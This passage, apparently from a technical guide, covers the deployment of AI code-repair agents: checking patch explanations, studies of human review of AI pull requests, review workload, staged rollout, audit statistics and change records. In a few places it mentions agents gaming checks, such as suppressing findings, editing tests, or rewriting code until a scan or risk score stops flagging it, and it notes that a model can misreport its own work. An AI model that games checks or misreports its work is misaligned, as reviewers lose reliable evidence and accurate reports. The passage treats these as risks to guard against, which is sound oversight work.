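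For ReInFix, 88% of the explanations the check flagged were incorrect, but it found only half of the incorrect ones. At these rates, about 42% of the explanations it let through would be incorrect. It also can't detect a mistake that the model justifies every time. A flag is therefore a good reason to examine a patch more closely, but the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that the explanation is correct.

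### One patch explained twice

Suppose the agent proposes this patch for the payment program:

```java
Account a = accounts.find(id);
if (a == null) throw new UnknownAccount(id);   // new line
a.credit(amount);
```

A weak explanation might read:

> This change adds a null check to prevent a potential crash, making the payment code more robust. All tests pass.

The same text would fit the wrong patch, which skips the payment. "Prevent a potential crash" is also misleading, because the correct patch still raises an error on purpose. All the tests pass, but none uses an unknown account.

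A better explanation makes claims that the reviewer can check one at a time. The file names and numbers here are invented:

| Claim | How the reviewer can check it |
|---|---|
| `find` returns `null` if no account has the given number. The old code then failed with a general error that did not name the account. | Read `Accounts.java`, line 41, and run the old code with account number 999, which does not exist |
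| `pay` now raises `UnknownAccount`, which names the account, before any balance changes. | Read the patch and run the new code with the same number |
| The transfer is still cancelled. `Transfer.run` is the only code in this repository that calls `pay`, and it cancels on any `RuntimeException`, which includes `UnknownAccount`. | Search for calls to `pay`, then read `Transfer.java`, line 88, and the declaration of `UnknownAccount` |
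| The test `unknownAccountCancelsTransfer` passes on both the old and the new code. A developer wrote it before the agent started. | Rerun the test on both versions and look up its date in the repository's history |
| The build, the rescan and all 212 older tests pass. None of those tests uses an unknown account. | Open the linked CI run and search the tests |
| **Unconfirmed:** a payment to an unknown account should fail. Nothing in the repository settles this. | Ask the owner of the payment code |

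The test in the fourth row is particularly useful because it would fail on the patch that skips the payment.

The reviewer should see the unconfirmed assumption first, since the other claims can't make up for it if it is false. If the owner says missing accounts are normal, the reviewer should reject the patch even though every other claim in the table is true.

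## Human review and the decision to merge

The explanation of the payment patch leaves open whether a payment to an unknown account should fail. Someone has to answer that question, decide whether to merge the patch, and take responsibility for the result. Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-generated code than with a colleague's, but records of their behaviour are less reassuring.

### What reviewers say they require

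Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, more than three quarters of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-generated pull requests. Respondents answered matching questions about pull requests written by people and pull requests generated mainly by AI:

| Answer | Written by a person | Generated by AI |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
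| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval if they can't verify part of the change in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve in that case and document the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Run or inspect tests to verify difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |

In a comparison of each person's two answers, 64.9% of respondents had lower initial trust in the AI-generated pull request, 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted the AI-generated one more. When asked directly, 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-generated changes.

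Respondents use tests more often on AI-generated code but less often accept passing tests as enough to approve it. The two findings are consistent because a passing test provides no evidence about cases it doesn't cover, such as a missing account in the payment program.

However, a reviewer's own reasoning may not be better evidence. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, programmers often confidently misjudged incorrect assertions about short functions. A reviewer who has reasoned through every critical case can turn the most doubtful ones into tests that others can rerun.

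The survey records what people say they do. The questions about human-written code always came first, on the same page as those about AI-generated code, so respondents could see the comparison and may have exaggerated the difference. They may also have pictured riskier changes when answering about AI-generated code.

### Owning the evidence

Rahman and colleagues interpret these answers as a problem of evidence ownership. A change comes with claims, such as "the transfer is still cancelled", and evidence for them, such as a passing test. A person owns that evidence if they can show that it supports the claim and will answer for it later. A colleague who writes a patch normally takes on this responsibility without being asked, but with generated code, it may not be assigned to anyone.

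A pull request needs someone who can explain and maintain the change, not just a name attached to it. When respondents chose the two things they would most like to receive with a change, about 13% chose a named maintenance owner, whether a person or an AI had written the code. The share who chose a statement that "I can explain and maintain this change" rose from 16.3% for human-written changes to 33.9% for AI-generated ones. The share who cited unclear ownership as a reason to stop reviewing also rose, from 14.6% to 29.3%.

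When deciding whether to trust AI-generated code, respondents mainly considered the person who had prompted the AI. That person's expertise influenced the trust of 57.5%, and the tool's reputation influenced 32.3%. But nobody prompts a repair agent that starts when a quality gate fails. If the agent works through old findings on a schedule, there is also no original pull request whose author could take over. The company therefore has to decide before the run who will be responsible for the evidence.

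A reviewer can check ownership by picking one claim and asking the named person how they know it is true. If that person can only repeat the agent's explanation, they don't own the evidence.

Rahman and colleagues derived this principle from survey responses and have not tested whether it prevents bad merges. They also warn of "understanding and ownership debt", which builds up when a team merges code that nobody can explain. The survey did not measure this debt, but the risk is easy to see for a repair agent that makes small changes throughout a codebase.

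### An experiment with authorship labels

If reviewers are as strict with AI-generated code as they say, labelling a change as AI-generated should make them more careful. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 385 participants. Each reviewed a set of changes that included a proposed code revision and decided whether to accept it. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex, whether the revision was labelled as written by a person or an AI, and whether the revision was correct.

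The label had no statistically supported effect on the decisions. Complexity did, because participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex.

The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Survey respondents compared human and AI authorship directly, while each participant in the experiment saw only one label and judged a specific piece of code. A real pull request also gives reviewers information that a label doesn't, such as who submitted it and whether that person can answer questions. The label may also have had an effect even though the experiment didn't find statistical support for one.

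For a repair agent, the experiment is probably the better guide to reviewers' behaviour, because its revisions were inline suggestions that a reviewer could accept with a single action, and the Sonar agent delivers many of its patches in that form. A company can label these suggestions as AI-generated to show their origin, but it should not count the label as a safeguard. It would do better to keep complex repairs out of the one-click format. A null check in a ten-line method suits an inline suggestion, but a repair that changes several branches of a long payment method should go into its own pull request, with a test.

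### How many agent pull requests get a human review

Many agent pull requests get no human review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79.0% of merged pull requests produced by a person and an AI together had no review or comment from anyone but the contributor, compared with 59.9% of those closed without merging. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, although a project would normally want the most scrutiny for contributors who know the code least. The pattern was reversed for changes written by people alone.

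*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations with AI projects and found a smaller difference. Pull requests with traces of AI use were typically less likely to be formally reviewed by a person other than the author, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that the difference depends on who submits the code and that heavy AI users may get less review on everything they submit. Human comments per thousand lines fell for pull requests both with and without traces of AI use.

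*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied received more comments on average than those from people. This seems to show more attention to agents' work, but a few long discussions can raise an average even if most pull requests get no comment. The study also found that agents' pull requests were merged faster on average, possibly because they were smaller and more focused.

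Security-related changes should get the most scrutiny. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) identified 675 of them among more than 33,000 agent pull requests on GitHub, in data up to August 2025. Maintainers had merged 52.4% of the 675. The researchers scanned the code before and after each change with Semgrep, a static analyser, and 104 of the changes (15.4%) introduced at least one new finding. Inefficient text-matching patterns that an attacker could use to slow a program down made up 36.2% of the findings, and opportunities to inject operating-system commands made up 13.0%.

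Some of these findings will be false positives. Still, a pipeline that rescans each patch could have flagged all 104 before a reviewer opened them, leaving the reviewer more time for problems that a scan can't find.

Reviewers' habits also change with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. Between their earliest and latest reviews, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The size of the pull requests did not explain this, and approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period. The study interprets the pattern as habituation under a growing workload. Reviewers could also have learned which agents to trust, and approval rates alone can't distinguish that from carelessness. A company would have to recheck some approved patches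 to find out.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at one software company as its developers adopted AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

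The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not account for all of this increase. The researchers' main estimate, which removes changes that affected everyone in the same month, is that AI use raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5.

Total volume grew 3.1-fold because the company also had more active developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore handled about twice as many pull requests, and the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

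Human review became less common and less thorough. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share approved without any comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment as before. The share of pull requests reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

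Pull requests labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review than unlabelled ones of similar size by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more comments. As in the study of 224 organisations, AI authorship alone doesn't explain the loss of review. But by the end of the study period, about 90% of the company's pull requests carried the AI label, so any general decline in review mostly affected AI-written code.

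This company is unusual because it gave developers unlimited use of commercial AI tools, had many new repositories and set a public target, so the researchers treat its gains as an upper bound. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so AI use was not randomly assigned.

### What flat revert rates show

As human review declined, the share of the company's pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly, and the share that were merged stayed roughly flat, going from 91% to 85%.

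The revert rate is evidence against a sudden rise in visible breakage. If human reviewers had been stopping many changes that would soon have visibly failed, less human review should have led to more reverts. He and colleagues can't tell whether the automated reviewers caught those changes instead or human reviewers had never caught many of them.

A revert rate can also fall while the number of failures grows. They estimate that AI use increased the number of reverts per developer 1.4-fold and the number of pull requests 1.8-fold. With the same increases, a team that merged 1,000 changes a month, including 20 reverts, would merge 1,800, including 28 reverts. Its revert rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.6%, but it would have eight more failures to deal with each month.

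Teams can also repair a bad change with another change instead of undoing it. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. Developers may have been fixing old defects or new ones that AI had introduced, and the company's records don't show which. The researchers found that in the one to two weeks after an AI-labelled change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This check misses fixes by other people and defects that take longer to appear.

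A low revert rate is weak evidence of quality, mainly because nobody reverts a change before noticing that it is wrong. A payment patch that silently skips unknown accounts could stay in place until an accountant finds the missing money, and an injection flaw could stay until an attacker uses it. The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because lenient reviewers can keep it high regardless of patch quality.

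### One week of review

A company can estimate its own review load before it switches on an agent. Suppose the agent delivers 150 patches a week, and six reviewers can each give them five hours. That makes 30 hours. These figures are invented, as are the review times in the table:

| How the team reviews | Hours needed per week |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes for each of the 150 patches | 50 |
| 12 minutes for each patch | 30 |
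| 3 minutes for each patch | 7.5 |
| An hour for the 10 riskiest, 20 minutes for 50 ordinary ones, and 20 minutes for a sample of 10 from the 90 simplest | 30 |

At 20 minutes per review, 60 patches a week join a queue that never gets shorter. The company can avoid the queue by allowing less time per patch, which is roughly what happens when reviewers start approving patches without comment. Participants in Gao and colleagues' experiment took a little under three minutes to judge a small change, so three minutes per patch is not an absurd figure. At that speed, the team could report that a person had reviewed every patch and still have most of its 30 hours left. The company therefore learns little from review coverage unless it also knows how long reviews take or what they catch.

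The last row fits the available time because 80 of the simplest patches get no human review. This reduces the evidence for those patches, which is acceptable only if a mistake in one does little harm. If the agent delivers twice as many patches in the same proportions, the 20 riskiest and 100 ordinary ones alone will need about 53 hours, more than the time available. The company would have to find more reviewers or slow the agent down.

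Some patches aren't worth reviewing because a developer could make the fix in less time. For example, a developer might delete an unused field by hand in five minutes, while reviewing an agent's patch for it takes 20. For such findings, the company should merge the patch automatically, let a developer fix the code, or turn off the rule that flagged it.

### Reviewing in layers

Reviewers can also examine some patches more closely than others. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues designed a layered, risk-based workflow for reviewing changes that a language model makes across several files. Rahman and colleagues report that 17 practitioners took part in the design and 43 people responded to a follow-up survey. The study examined what reviewers need and how they rated the design, but it did not measure how many wrong patches they catch with it.

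A repair patch could go through layers like these, which are an illustration and not the workflow from that study:

1. Read the finding, the unconfirmed assumptions and the results of the automatic checks. Reject the patch if an assumption is false, and find the right person to ask if nobody present knows.
2. Read the changed lines, and compare the result of one input before and after the patch.
3. Read the code that calls the changed function, run the program on unusual inputs, and look for effects in other files.

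A reviewer could stop after the second layer for an ordinary repair and read all three for payment code. Starting with the assumptions also saves time, because a reviewer who finds a false one can avoid spending half an hour tracing how the program cancels transfers.

In any layered review, someone has to choose the depth before knowing what is in the patch. A patch that looks routine gets a shallow review, which is likely to miss a mistake outside the changed lines. Reviewers should be free to go deeper than the rules require, and a few patches chosen at random should always go through every layer.

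### Merging by the pull request's author

The company also has to decide who can accept a patch. With the Sonar agent, only the author of the original pull request can commit the suggested fixes. The author has just been working on the code and may know, for example, whether an account can be missing. The rule also gives each patch a clear owner and prevents anyone else from adding an agent's changes to a colleague's work.

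However, the pull request's author wants the quality gate to pass, and accepting the agent's suggestions is an easy way to make that happen. A tired developer can accept ten in a minute. The author may also have generated the original code with another agent and know little about it. If no second person has to approve the pull request, the agent's patch can be merged without review or comment from anyone else, as were 79% of the merged changes in *On Autopilot?*.

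If the author commits the agent's fix after a colleague has approved the pull request, the author can merge it without the colleague ever seeing it. GitHub and similar services have a setting that prevents this by cancelling earlier approvals when new commits arrive, and a company that uses a repair agent should turn it on.

### Approval by a code owner

Many code hosts let a company list who is responsible for each part of the code and require approval from one of those people. For the payment patch, this rule sends the open question to someone who can probably answer it. It also works for scheduled repairs, which have no original author, and for patches to code whose author has left.

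Using a code ownership list to choose reviewers fails when the list is out of date or names a whole team, so that each member assumes another will look. Owners are usually assigned by file and folder, but a patch may affect code elsewhere. If an agent makes a public field private, the file's owner approves the change, but nobody asks the people whose programs will break. The agent could also edit the list, so the company should require separate approval for any change to it.

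Code owners have limited time too. If one person owns the payment code and the agent opens thirty pull requests there in a morning, the owner can delay them all or approve them unread. A limit on open agent pull requests per owner would be more useful here than one limit for the whole company.

### Expert approval for risky changes

A company can reserve its most experienced people for changes that could do the most damage. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes a randomised trial in which Meta tested a version of this on 15,794 changes that a language model had placed in the riskiest 5%. The trial was not specifically on AI-written code. Rui Abreu, one of the researchers, described Meta's risk models at the Shonan meeting.

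Half of the changes went through normal review. For the other half, the system added a recommended reviewer and showed the author a warning if they tried to merge without resolving the risk. Authors could resolve it by getting approval from that reviewer or another highly recommended one, or by adding a plan for a safe rollback. They could also override the warning by giving a reason, which the system logged.

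With the extra reviewer and the warning, authors abandoned 13% more changes, reviewers wrote 6% more comments, and 9.6% more changes ended below the high-risk threshold. The time from publishing a change to merging it grew by only 0.45%. These are relative increases. Reviewers' active reading time rose by about 1%, so much of the effect may have come from authors reconsidering their changes after seeing the warning. The trial introduced the warning and the reviewer together, so it can't separate their effects.

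None of the reported measures counts incidents after release. A lower risk score may mean that a change became safer, or only that the author rewrote it until the model rated it lower. The same doubt applies when an agent edits its code until the scan finds no problems.

Engineers also complained that the recommended reviewers often lacked the relevant context. Paraspatki and colleagues built a new recommender that gives more weight to substantive comments, knowledge of the files and past work with the author. In a second trial, the reviewers it recommended wrote 9.9% more comments and accepted 7.8% more changes than those recommended by the old one. A company that requires "senior approval" should therefore choose reviewers for their knowledge of the code as well as their rank, because a senior engineer who has never worked on payments may not know what should happen to a missing account.

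Expert approval also depends on recognising which changes are risky. An agent's one-line null check in payment code looks harmless, and a model that scores risk from the text of the change might rate it low-risk. A fixed list of sensitive code, such as payments, login and permissions, would flag the change whatever its score.

### Automatic merging

For some patches, the company may decide that no person has to approve them. This frees reviewers for harder work and removes a step that may have become a formality. The class has to be narrow enough for software to check membership from the patch itself. For unused private fields, the rule could require the same build, scan, tests and text search as before, with two added conditions:

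- The patch deletes only the reported field and touches no other line.
- The agent's first attempt passes every check, with the main branch's settings.

A suppression or a test edit then fails the rule automatically. A rule such as "all low-severity findings" would be much less safe because it would include the public field in the published library.

Automatic merging can repeat one mistake many times. Suppose a program builds the names of fields while it runs, so a text search doesn't find them. An agent could delete such fields from forty classes in one night, and every patch would satisfy the rule for automatic merging. A person reviewing the patches one by one might notice the pattern after the third. Merging a few patches at a time, and pausing long enough for failures to appear, limits the damage.

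The class also tends to grow, because each extension saves time immediately, while its mistakes appear later, if at all. Late in He and colleagues' study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, and its merge and revert rates showed no sign of a problem. For the reasons above, those rates would be weak evidence for widening the class.

Nobody reads these patches before they merge, so nobody can explain each one. Instead, the person who approved the rule can be responsible for the evidence for the whole class. That person should be able to explain why patches that meet the conditions are safe, and should be contacted when one of them isn't.

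## Releasing the agent in stages, keeping records and measuring results

A company can't know how often its agent's patches are wrong until the agent has worked on the company's own code. So it has to start small, keep records and measure the results before it gives the agent more freedom. Several large companies have published figures from their deployments, but most show how many patches developers accepted, and an accepted patch can still be wrong.

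### Four published deployments

*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Engineering Agent, which repairs code after a test fails. *BitsAI-Fix* (Li, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. It fixes findings from linters, which are mostly simple static analysers. *WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2025) covers 25 months of AI-generated changes at WhatsApp, which Meta owns. The table compares one of WhatsApp's tasks with the other two systems and Sonar's agent.

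| System | Task | Scale | Period | Result | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering Agent (Meta) | Repair code after a test failure | 1,589 patches sent for review | February to April 2025 | 405 merged (25.5%) | The engineers reviewing each patch |
| BitsAI-Fix (ByteDance) | Fix linter findings | Over 12,000 findings fixed, over 5,000 developers | Pilot before May 2025, then full release | Accuracy rose from 73.7% to 84.8% in the pilot | Senior engineers labelling real fixes |
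| WhatsCode (WhatsApp) | Replace calls to an unsafe Erlang library | 632 patches | 2024 | 564 merged (89%), 312 of them after edits | A dedicated team of reviewers |
| SonarQube Remediation Agent | Fix SonarQube findings | Not published | Closed alpha July 2025, wider beta October 2025, open beta April 2026 | No rate published | One client, in quoted feedback |

### Meta's pipeline and its model judge

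At Meta, a rule-based program collects the details of a failing test, looks for the change that broke it and assigns the failure to an engineer. The agent can then take 15 actions, such as searching for a method, editing a file and running the tests, but it has no terminal. As it works, it receives the results of static analysis and the tests. On 123 past failures, this feedback raised the share it solved in one run from 28.5% to 42.3%.

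Once a patch passes the test, a language model judges whether an engineer would accept it, and the system discards the patch if the answer is no. The remaining patches go through CI and then to a human reviewer, who also gets a link to the agent's steps.

Meta tried the judge on 244 patches that engineers had labelled. It wrongly accepted 115 of the 187 unacceptable patches (a false success rate of 61%) and wrongly rejected 11 of the 57 acceptable ones (a false alarm rate of 19%). One of the paper's tables appears to swap the two classes, but the counts are clear. The unacceptable patches include some that work but, for example, use an outdated library.

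The judge raised the share of acceptable patches only from 23% to 29%. Maddila and colleagues emphasise that 87% of its rejections were right, but 77% of the patches were unacceptable to begin with, so random rejection would have been right 77% of the time.

Meta released the agent to a random 10% of test failures, then to 50%, and finally to all of them. During the early stages, the team checked a random sample of patches by hand. Maddila and colleagues don't publish the results, which would have been better evidence of correctness than the merge rate.

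### Why the rates cannot be ranked

ByteDance's 84.8% and Meta's 25.5% aren't directly comparable, because ByteDance's system fixes linter findings and Meta's fixes failing tests. A linter finding includes the rule and the line that breaks it, whereas an agent fixing a failing test has to work out whether the mistake is in the program, the test or a dependency.

The two companies also count different things. Meta divides merged patches by all the patches it sent for review, including the roughly one-fifth that nobody reviewed. Maddila and colleagues classified 100 comments from engineers, 47 of which concerned tests that someone had already fixed or that failed only intermittently. The comments were not a random sample, but they show that Meta's rate counts some patches as failures because they arrived too late. Meta now reruns the failing test several steps earlier, before the agent starts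 work.

ByteDance's figure is the share of fixes that senior engineers judged accurate, whether or not anyone merged them. It comes closer to a correctness rate than the other figures in the table, but Li and colleagues at ByteDance do not say how many fixes the engineers labelled or what criteria they used. The figure is easy to confuse with the model's 84.68% score on an offline test, where a fix only had to compile and pass a new scan.

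ByteDance's count of 12,000 fixes uses a different measure again. The company first counted clicks on an "adopt" button, but most developers preferred to make the change in their own editor, so it now counts a fix as adopted if the developer's submitted change contains the whole suggestion. This excludes suggestions that developers adopted with a small edit and presumably includes some fixes they would have written anyway. Without the number of suggestions shown, nobody can calculate an acceptance rate from the count.

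A rejection doesn't prove that a patch was wrong either. One ByteDance developer rejected a fix for a possible integer overflow because it also reworded an error message and added a return statement. CodeCureAgent's 86.3% avoids this problem because a researcher judged those patches for correctness, but it doesn't measure whether the projects' maintainers would have merged them.

### Three success rates from the same 632 patches

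At WhatsApp, reviewers merged 252 of the Erlang patches as they were and 312 after editing them. They abandoned the other 68, of which 16 were duplicates and 52 contained code that Mao and colleagues describe as "beyond saving". These counts support three different rates:

| What counts as a success | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Merged, with or without edits | (252 + 312) / 632 | 89% |
| Merged without edits | 252 / 632 | 40% |
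| Merged without edits, leaving out edited patches and duplicates | 252 / 304 | 83% |

Mao and colleagues report the first and third rates. The 89% rate measures how often a patch was useful to a reviewer willing to finish it, so a company that expects its developers to edit patches could reasonably use it. The 40% rate is more relevant to automatic merging because nobody will edit the patches before they are merged.

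The 40% isn't a correctness rate, though. Most of the edits were minor, such as changes to formatting or names, so many of the edited patches may have been correct from the start. Reviewers may also have missed mistakes in the 252 patches they didn't edit.

WhatsApp used the same system on ten other kinds of finding, with merge rates from 9% to 100%, though the 100% was for only 15 patches. Part of the variation came from who reviewed the patches. Dedicated reviewers handled the Erlang patches (83% merged, by the third calculation) and another group (87% merged). The system sent a large group of Android patches to code owners across the organisation for review, and 31% were merged. Those owners ignored more patches, and the system eventually abandoned the ignored ones and created them again. A company comparing two agents by acceptance rate should therefore give them the same findings and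 the same reviewers.

### What Sonar has published

Mirchev and colleagues describe Sonar's staged release of the agent but do not report acceptance or correctness rates, or the number of patches or customers. Sources also differ on the dates. Sarkar (2026), in *Beyond finding issues*, places the closed beta in February 2026 and its opening in March. The Straits Times' *New AI debugging tool to tackle cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that Sonar tested the agent with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority before the commercial release, but gives no results.

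The customer feedback comes from one company, which had used the agent on its most severe findings. It reported saving 1,250 hours of "technical debt time", which is probably SonarQube's own estimate of repair time. The 91 minutes in the PDF.js demonstration are also a SonarQube estimate of repair time. One of the customer's developers said the agent helped keep the code clean and suggested improvements to logic and function names. The feedback is evidence that a customer liked the agent, but not that its patches were correct.

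Customers have a financial reason to collect better figures themselves. Under its terms of sale, Sonar counts each suggestion it shows toward the customer's monthly allowance, whether or not a developer accepts it (Sonar, 2026). If developers accept 40% of the suggestions, each accepted fix uses an average of 2.5 suggestions from the allowance.

A company that counts only pull requests will overestimate how often the agent can repair a finding because, according to Sonar, customers never see fixes that fail the rescan. The company also needs to check the agent's activity page and logs, which record failed runs.

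### What happens after the merge

Code can look good in review and still fail later. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports on a New Relic survey in which leaders of US technology companies rated AI-generated code above their own engineers' code at review. The same survey attributed nearly twice as many critical runtime issues to AI-generated code as to peer-reviewed human code. New Relic sells monitoring software, so it benefits from this conclusion. Mao and colleagues report equivalent bug rates in AI-generated and human code at WhatsApp, but they publish no data. A company therefore has to compare how often AI-generated and human code fail in its own software.

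Reverts are the easiest thing to count, but in the study of 802 developers the revert rate stayed roughly flat even as human review declined. The count is more useful if it also includes later fixes to the lines the agent changed, and if the company compares it with the same count for developers' own repairs of the same kind of finding. A release like Meta's allows this comparison because the agent handles a random 10% of findings and developers repair the rest, so the two groups should be equally difficult.

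A reopened finding is one that comes back after a patch was supposed to have fixed it, or one whose suppression a developer later reverses. To count these, the analyser has to recognise a finding after the code around it has moved, which Mirchev and colleagues found difficult. If the analyser reports an old finding as new, the makers of a repair agent can't tell whether the agent broke something or failed to repair it, though the mistake does little harm otherwise. Counting reopened findings also misses patches that hide a problem from the analyser.

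Incidents are the most direct evidence of harm, but they are rare and may occur months after the merge, and someone has to trace them to a change. WhatsApp's AI assistant for this work identified the root cause of 21% of production outages, so a company shouldn't leave the tracing to software alone. Investigators can add a question to their incident form about whether an agent wrote any of the code involved.

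### What a clean audit allows a company to claim

An audit finds mistakes that haven't caused visible trouble yet. The company picks accepted patches at random, and someone other than the original approver examines each one thoroughly, along with the code that calls it.

Suppose that a share *p* of all accepted patches is wrong and the auditor checks *n* of them. The chance that none of the *n* is wrong is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit, set this chance to 5% and solve:

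(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*

| Patches audited, none of them wrong | Upper limit on the share of wrong patches | Auditor's time at 20 minutes per patch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 3 hours |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10 hours |
| 100 | 3.0% | 33 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 hours |

If the company audits a sample of 100 merged patches and finds none wrong, it can claim with 95% confidence that at most 3% of all the merged patches are wrong. If more than 3% were wrong, an audit of this size would find at least one of them more than 95% of the time. The company still can't claim that every patch is correct, because if it had merged 5,000 patches, as many as 150 could be wrong.

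Sonar sensibly advises customers to try the agent on one or two repositories first, and says "a short session is usually enough to judge fit". A short session may be enough to find out whether developers like the agent, but not how often its patches are wrong. An agent that gets one patch in four wrong could still produce ten good ones in a row.

The formula holds only if the auditor notices every wrong patch. If the auditor notices only a share *d* of them, the limit rises to about 3/(*n* × *d*). For an auditor who misses half, the limit after 100 patches is therefore about 6% instead of 3%. The company can estimate *d* by mixing patches it knows to be wrong into the audit.

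The result also applies only to the mix of patches in the sample. If 95 of the 100 patches deleted unused fields and 5 changed payment code, the audit provides almost no evidence about payments, because the upper limit on the rate of bad patches after five clean ones is 45%. A company should audit each kind of finding separately and include suppressions.

If the auditor finds one wrong patch in 100, the limit rises from 3.0% to about 4.7%. The company should restart the count only after changing the agent, not after just fixing that patch, and should keep the earlier result on file. If 3% of the agent's patches are wrong, each new audit of 100 has about a 5% chance of finding none, so a company that keeps restarting without changing the agent will eventually get a clean result.

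### The record of each change

None of these measures works unless the company can tell which changes came from the agent and how it made them. Here is a possible record for the payment patch, with invented details:

```yaml
record:      5521
finding:     java:S2259 (possible null), Payments.java line 52
base commit: 4f1c9e2
agent:       repair-agent 3.2, prompt version 17
model:       claude-opus-4-8
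attempts:    2
tool runs:   11 searches, 2 edits, 2 rescans
checks:      build, rescan and 213 tests passed (CI run 90417)
explanation: stored as the reviewer saw it
approver:    owner of the payment code
confirmed:   a payment to an unknown account should fail
```

The software that runs the agent should write the first eight entries, because a model can misreport its own work. If a version of the model turns out to repeat a mistake, the company can use the records to find every patch that version wrote.

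The last entry records what the approver established, because a name alone doesn't show whether the approver asked about missing accounts or only clicked the button. Mao and colleagues saw some WhatsApp reviewers approve AI-generated changes as though the changes had no effect, and take no responsibility for them, while others felt responsible for everything that followed.

### Marking the agent's work in commits and builds

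Git, which most companies use to track code changes, records an author for each commit. Commits that an agent makes under its own account are therefore easy to find. If a developer commits the agent's suggestion, Git may list only the developer as the author, so the commit message has to name the agent.

The usual way to record an agent's involvement is to add a line at the end of the commit message. Many tools, including Claude Code, use `Co-authored-by`. The Linux kernel project asks for `Assisted-by`, followed by the agent and the model version. It forbids agents from adding `Signed-off-by`, because contributors use that line to certify that they have the right to submit the code, and only a person can do that. A company can also add its own line with the number of the repair record.

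These lines are ordinary text that anyone can leave out or delete, and they can disappear when a team combines several commits into one. A cryptographic signature on the commit is harder to forge, but it shows only who held the signing key, not who or what wrote the code. It is therefore safer for the pipeline to add the lines and reject any pull request from an agent that lacks them.

Build provenance is a signed record from the build system identifying the commit and build process that produced a program file. SLSA, an open specification for protecting software from tampering, defines a common format for it. Provenance connects a release to its commits, and the commit messages connect those to the repair records, so the company can list the releases that contain a given patch. A manufacturer with 24 hours to send an early warning about an exploited vulnerability should not have to compile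 that list by hand. Provenance does not identify the author of any line.

### Records without customer code

A complete record of an agent's run would include the code it read, but a vendor such as Sonar has to keep customers' code out of its logs. Mirchev and colleagues still say a proper audit trail has been crucial to their confidence in the agent.

The vendor and the customer can each keep part of the record. The vendor keeps the run's number, the model version, the time and type of each action, and the results of the checks. The customer keeps the finding, the patch and the explanation in its own systems under the same number. It also stores the agent's starting commit and the file names and line numbers of each search result, so it can reconstruct what the agent read without keeping a second copy of the code.

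When something goes wrong, the vendor's engineers need either the customer's permission to look at the code or a small example that reproduces the problem. The customer should agree on a procedure for this in advance.

Code can end up in the vendor's logs. The model provider also receives code, and its terms determine how long it keeps the data. Explanations can quote code too, so if the finding is a leaked password, the record should give the password's location but never the password itself.

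### When to widen or withdraw the agent's autonomy

WhatsApp divides its automation into four levels, from autonomous operation for low-risk tasks to work led by a person with AI assistance. Sonar offers an intermediate option for groups of related repairs, which it calls campaigns. The agent can merge each step into a separate branch by itself, and a person reviews the combined result before it reaches the main branch. This requires fewer approvals, but it can leave the reviewer with one large, complex change, where mistakes are easiest to miss.

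A company should set its criteria before it sees the results and apply them to one kind of finding at a time. These are illustrative, for unused private fields:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Propose patches for a random 10% of findings | Every patch has a complete record, and an audit of 30 accepted patches finds none wrong |
| Full use with review | Propose patches for all findings of this kind | An audit of 100 finds none wrong, and no incident or unexplained reopened finding traces back to the agent |
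| Automatic merging | Merge patches that meet the fixed rule | None; the company keeps auditing a random sample |

The earlier formula for an extra check helps decide whether the last step makes sense. Suppose the audit gives an upper limit of 3% on the share of wrong patches, and a review takes 20 minutes and catches half of them. The review is then worth doing only if a wrong merge loses more than about 22 hours of work. A wrong merge involving unused private fields loses far less, so the company can drop the review for those patches. The same audit result wouldn't justify automatic merging for a published library or payment code.

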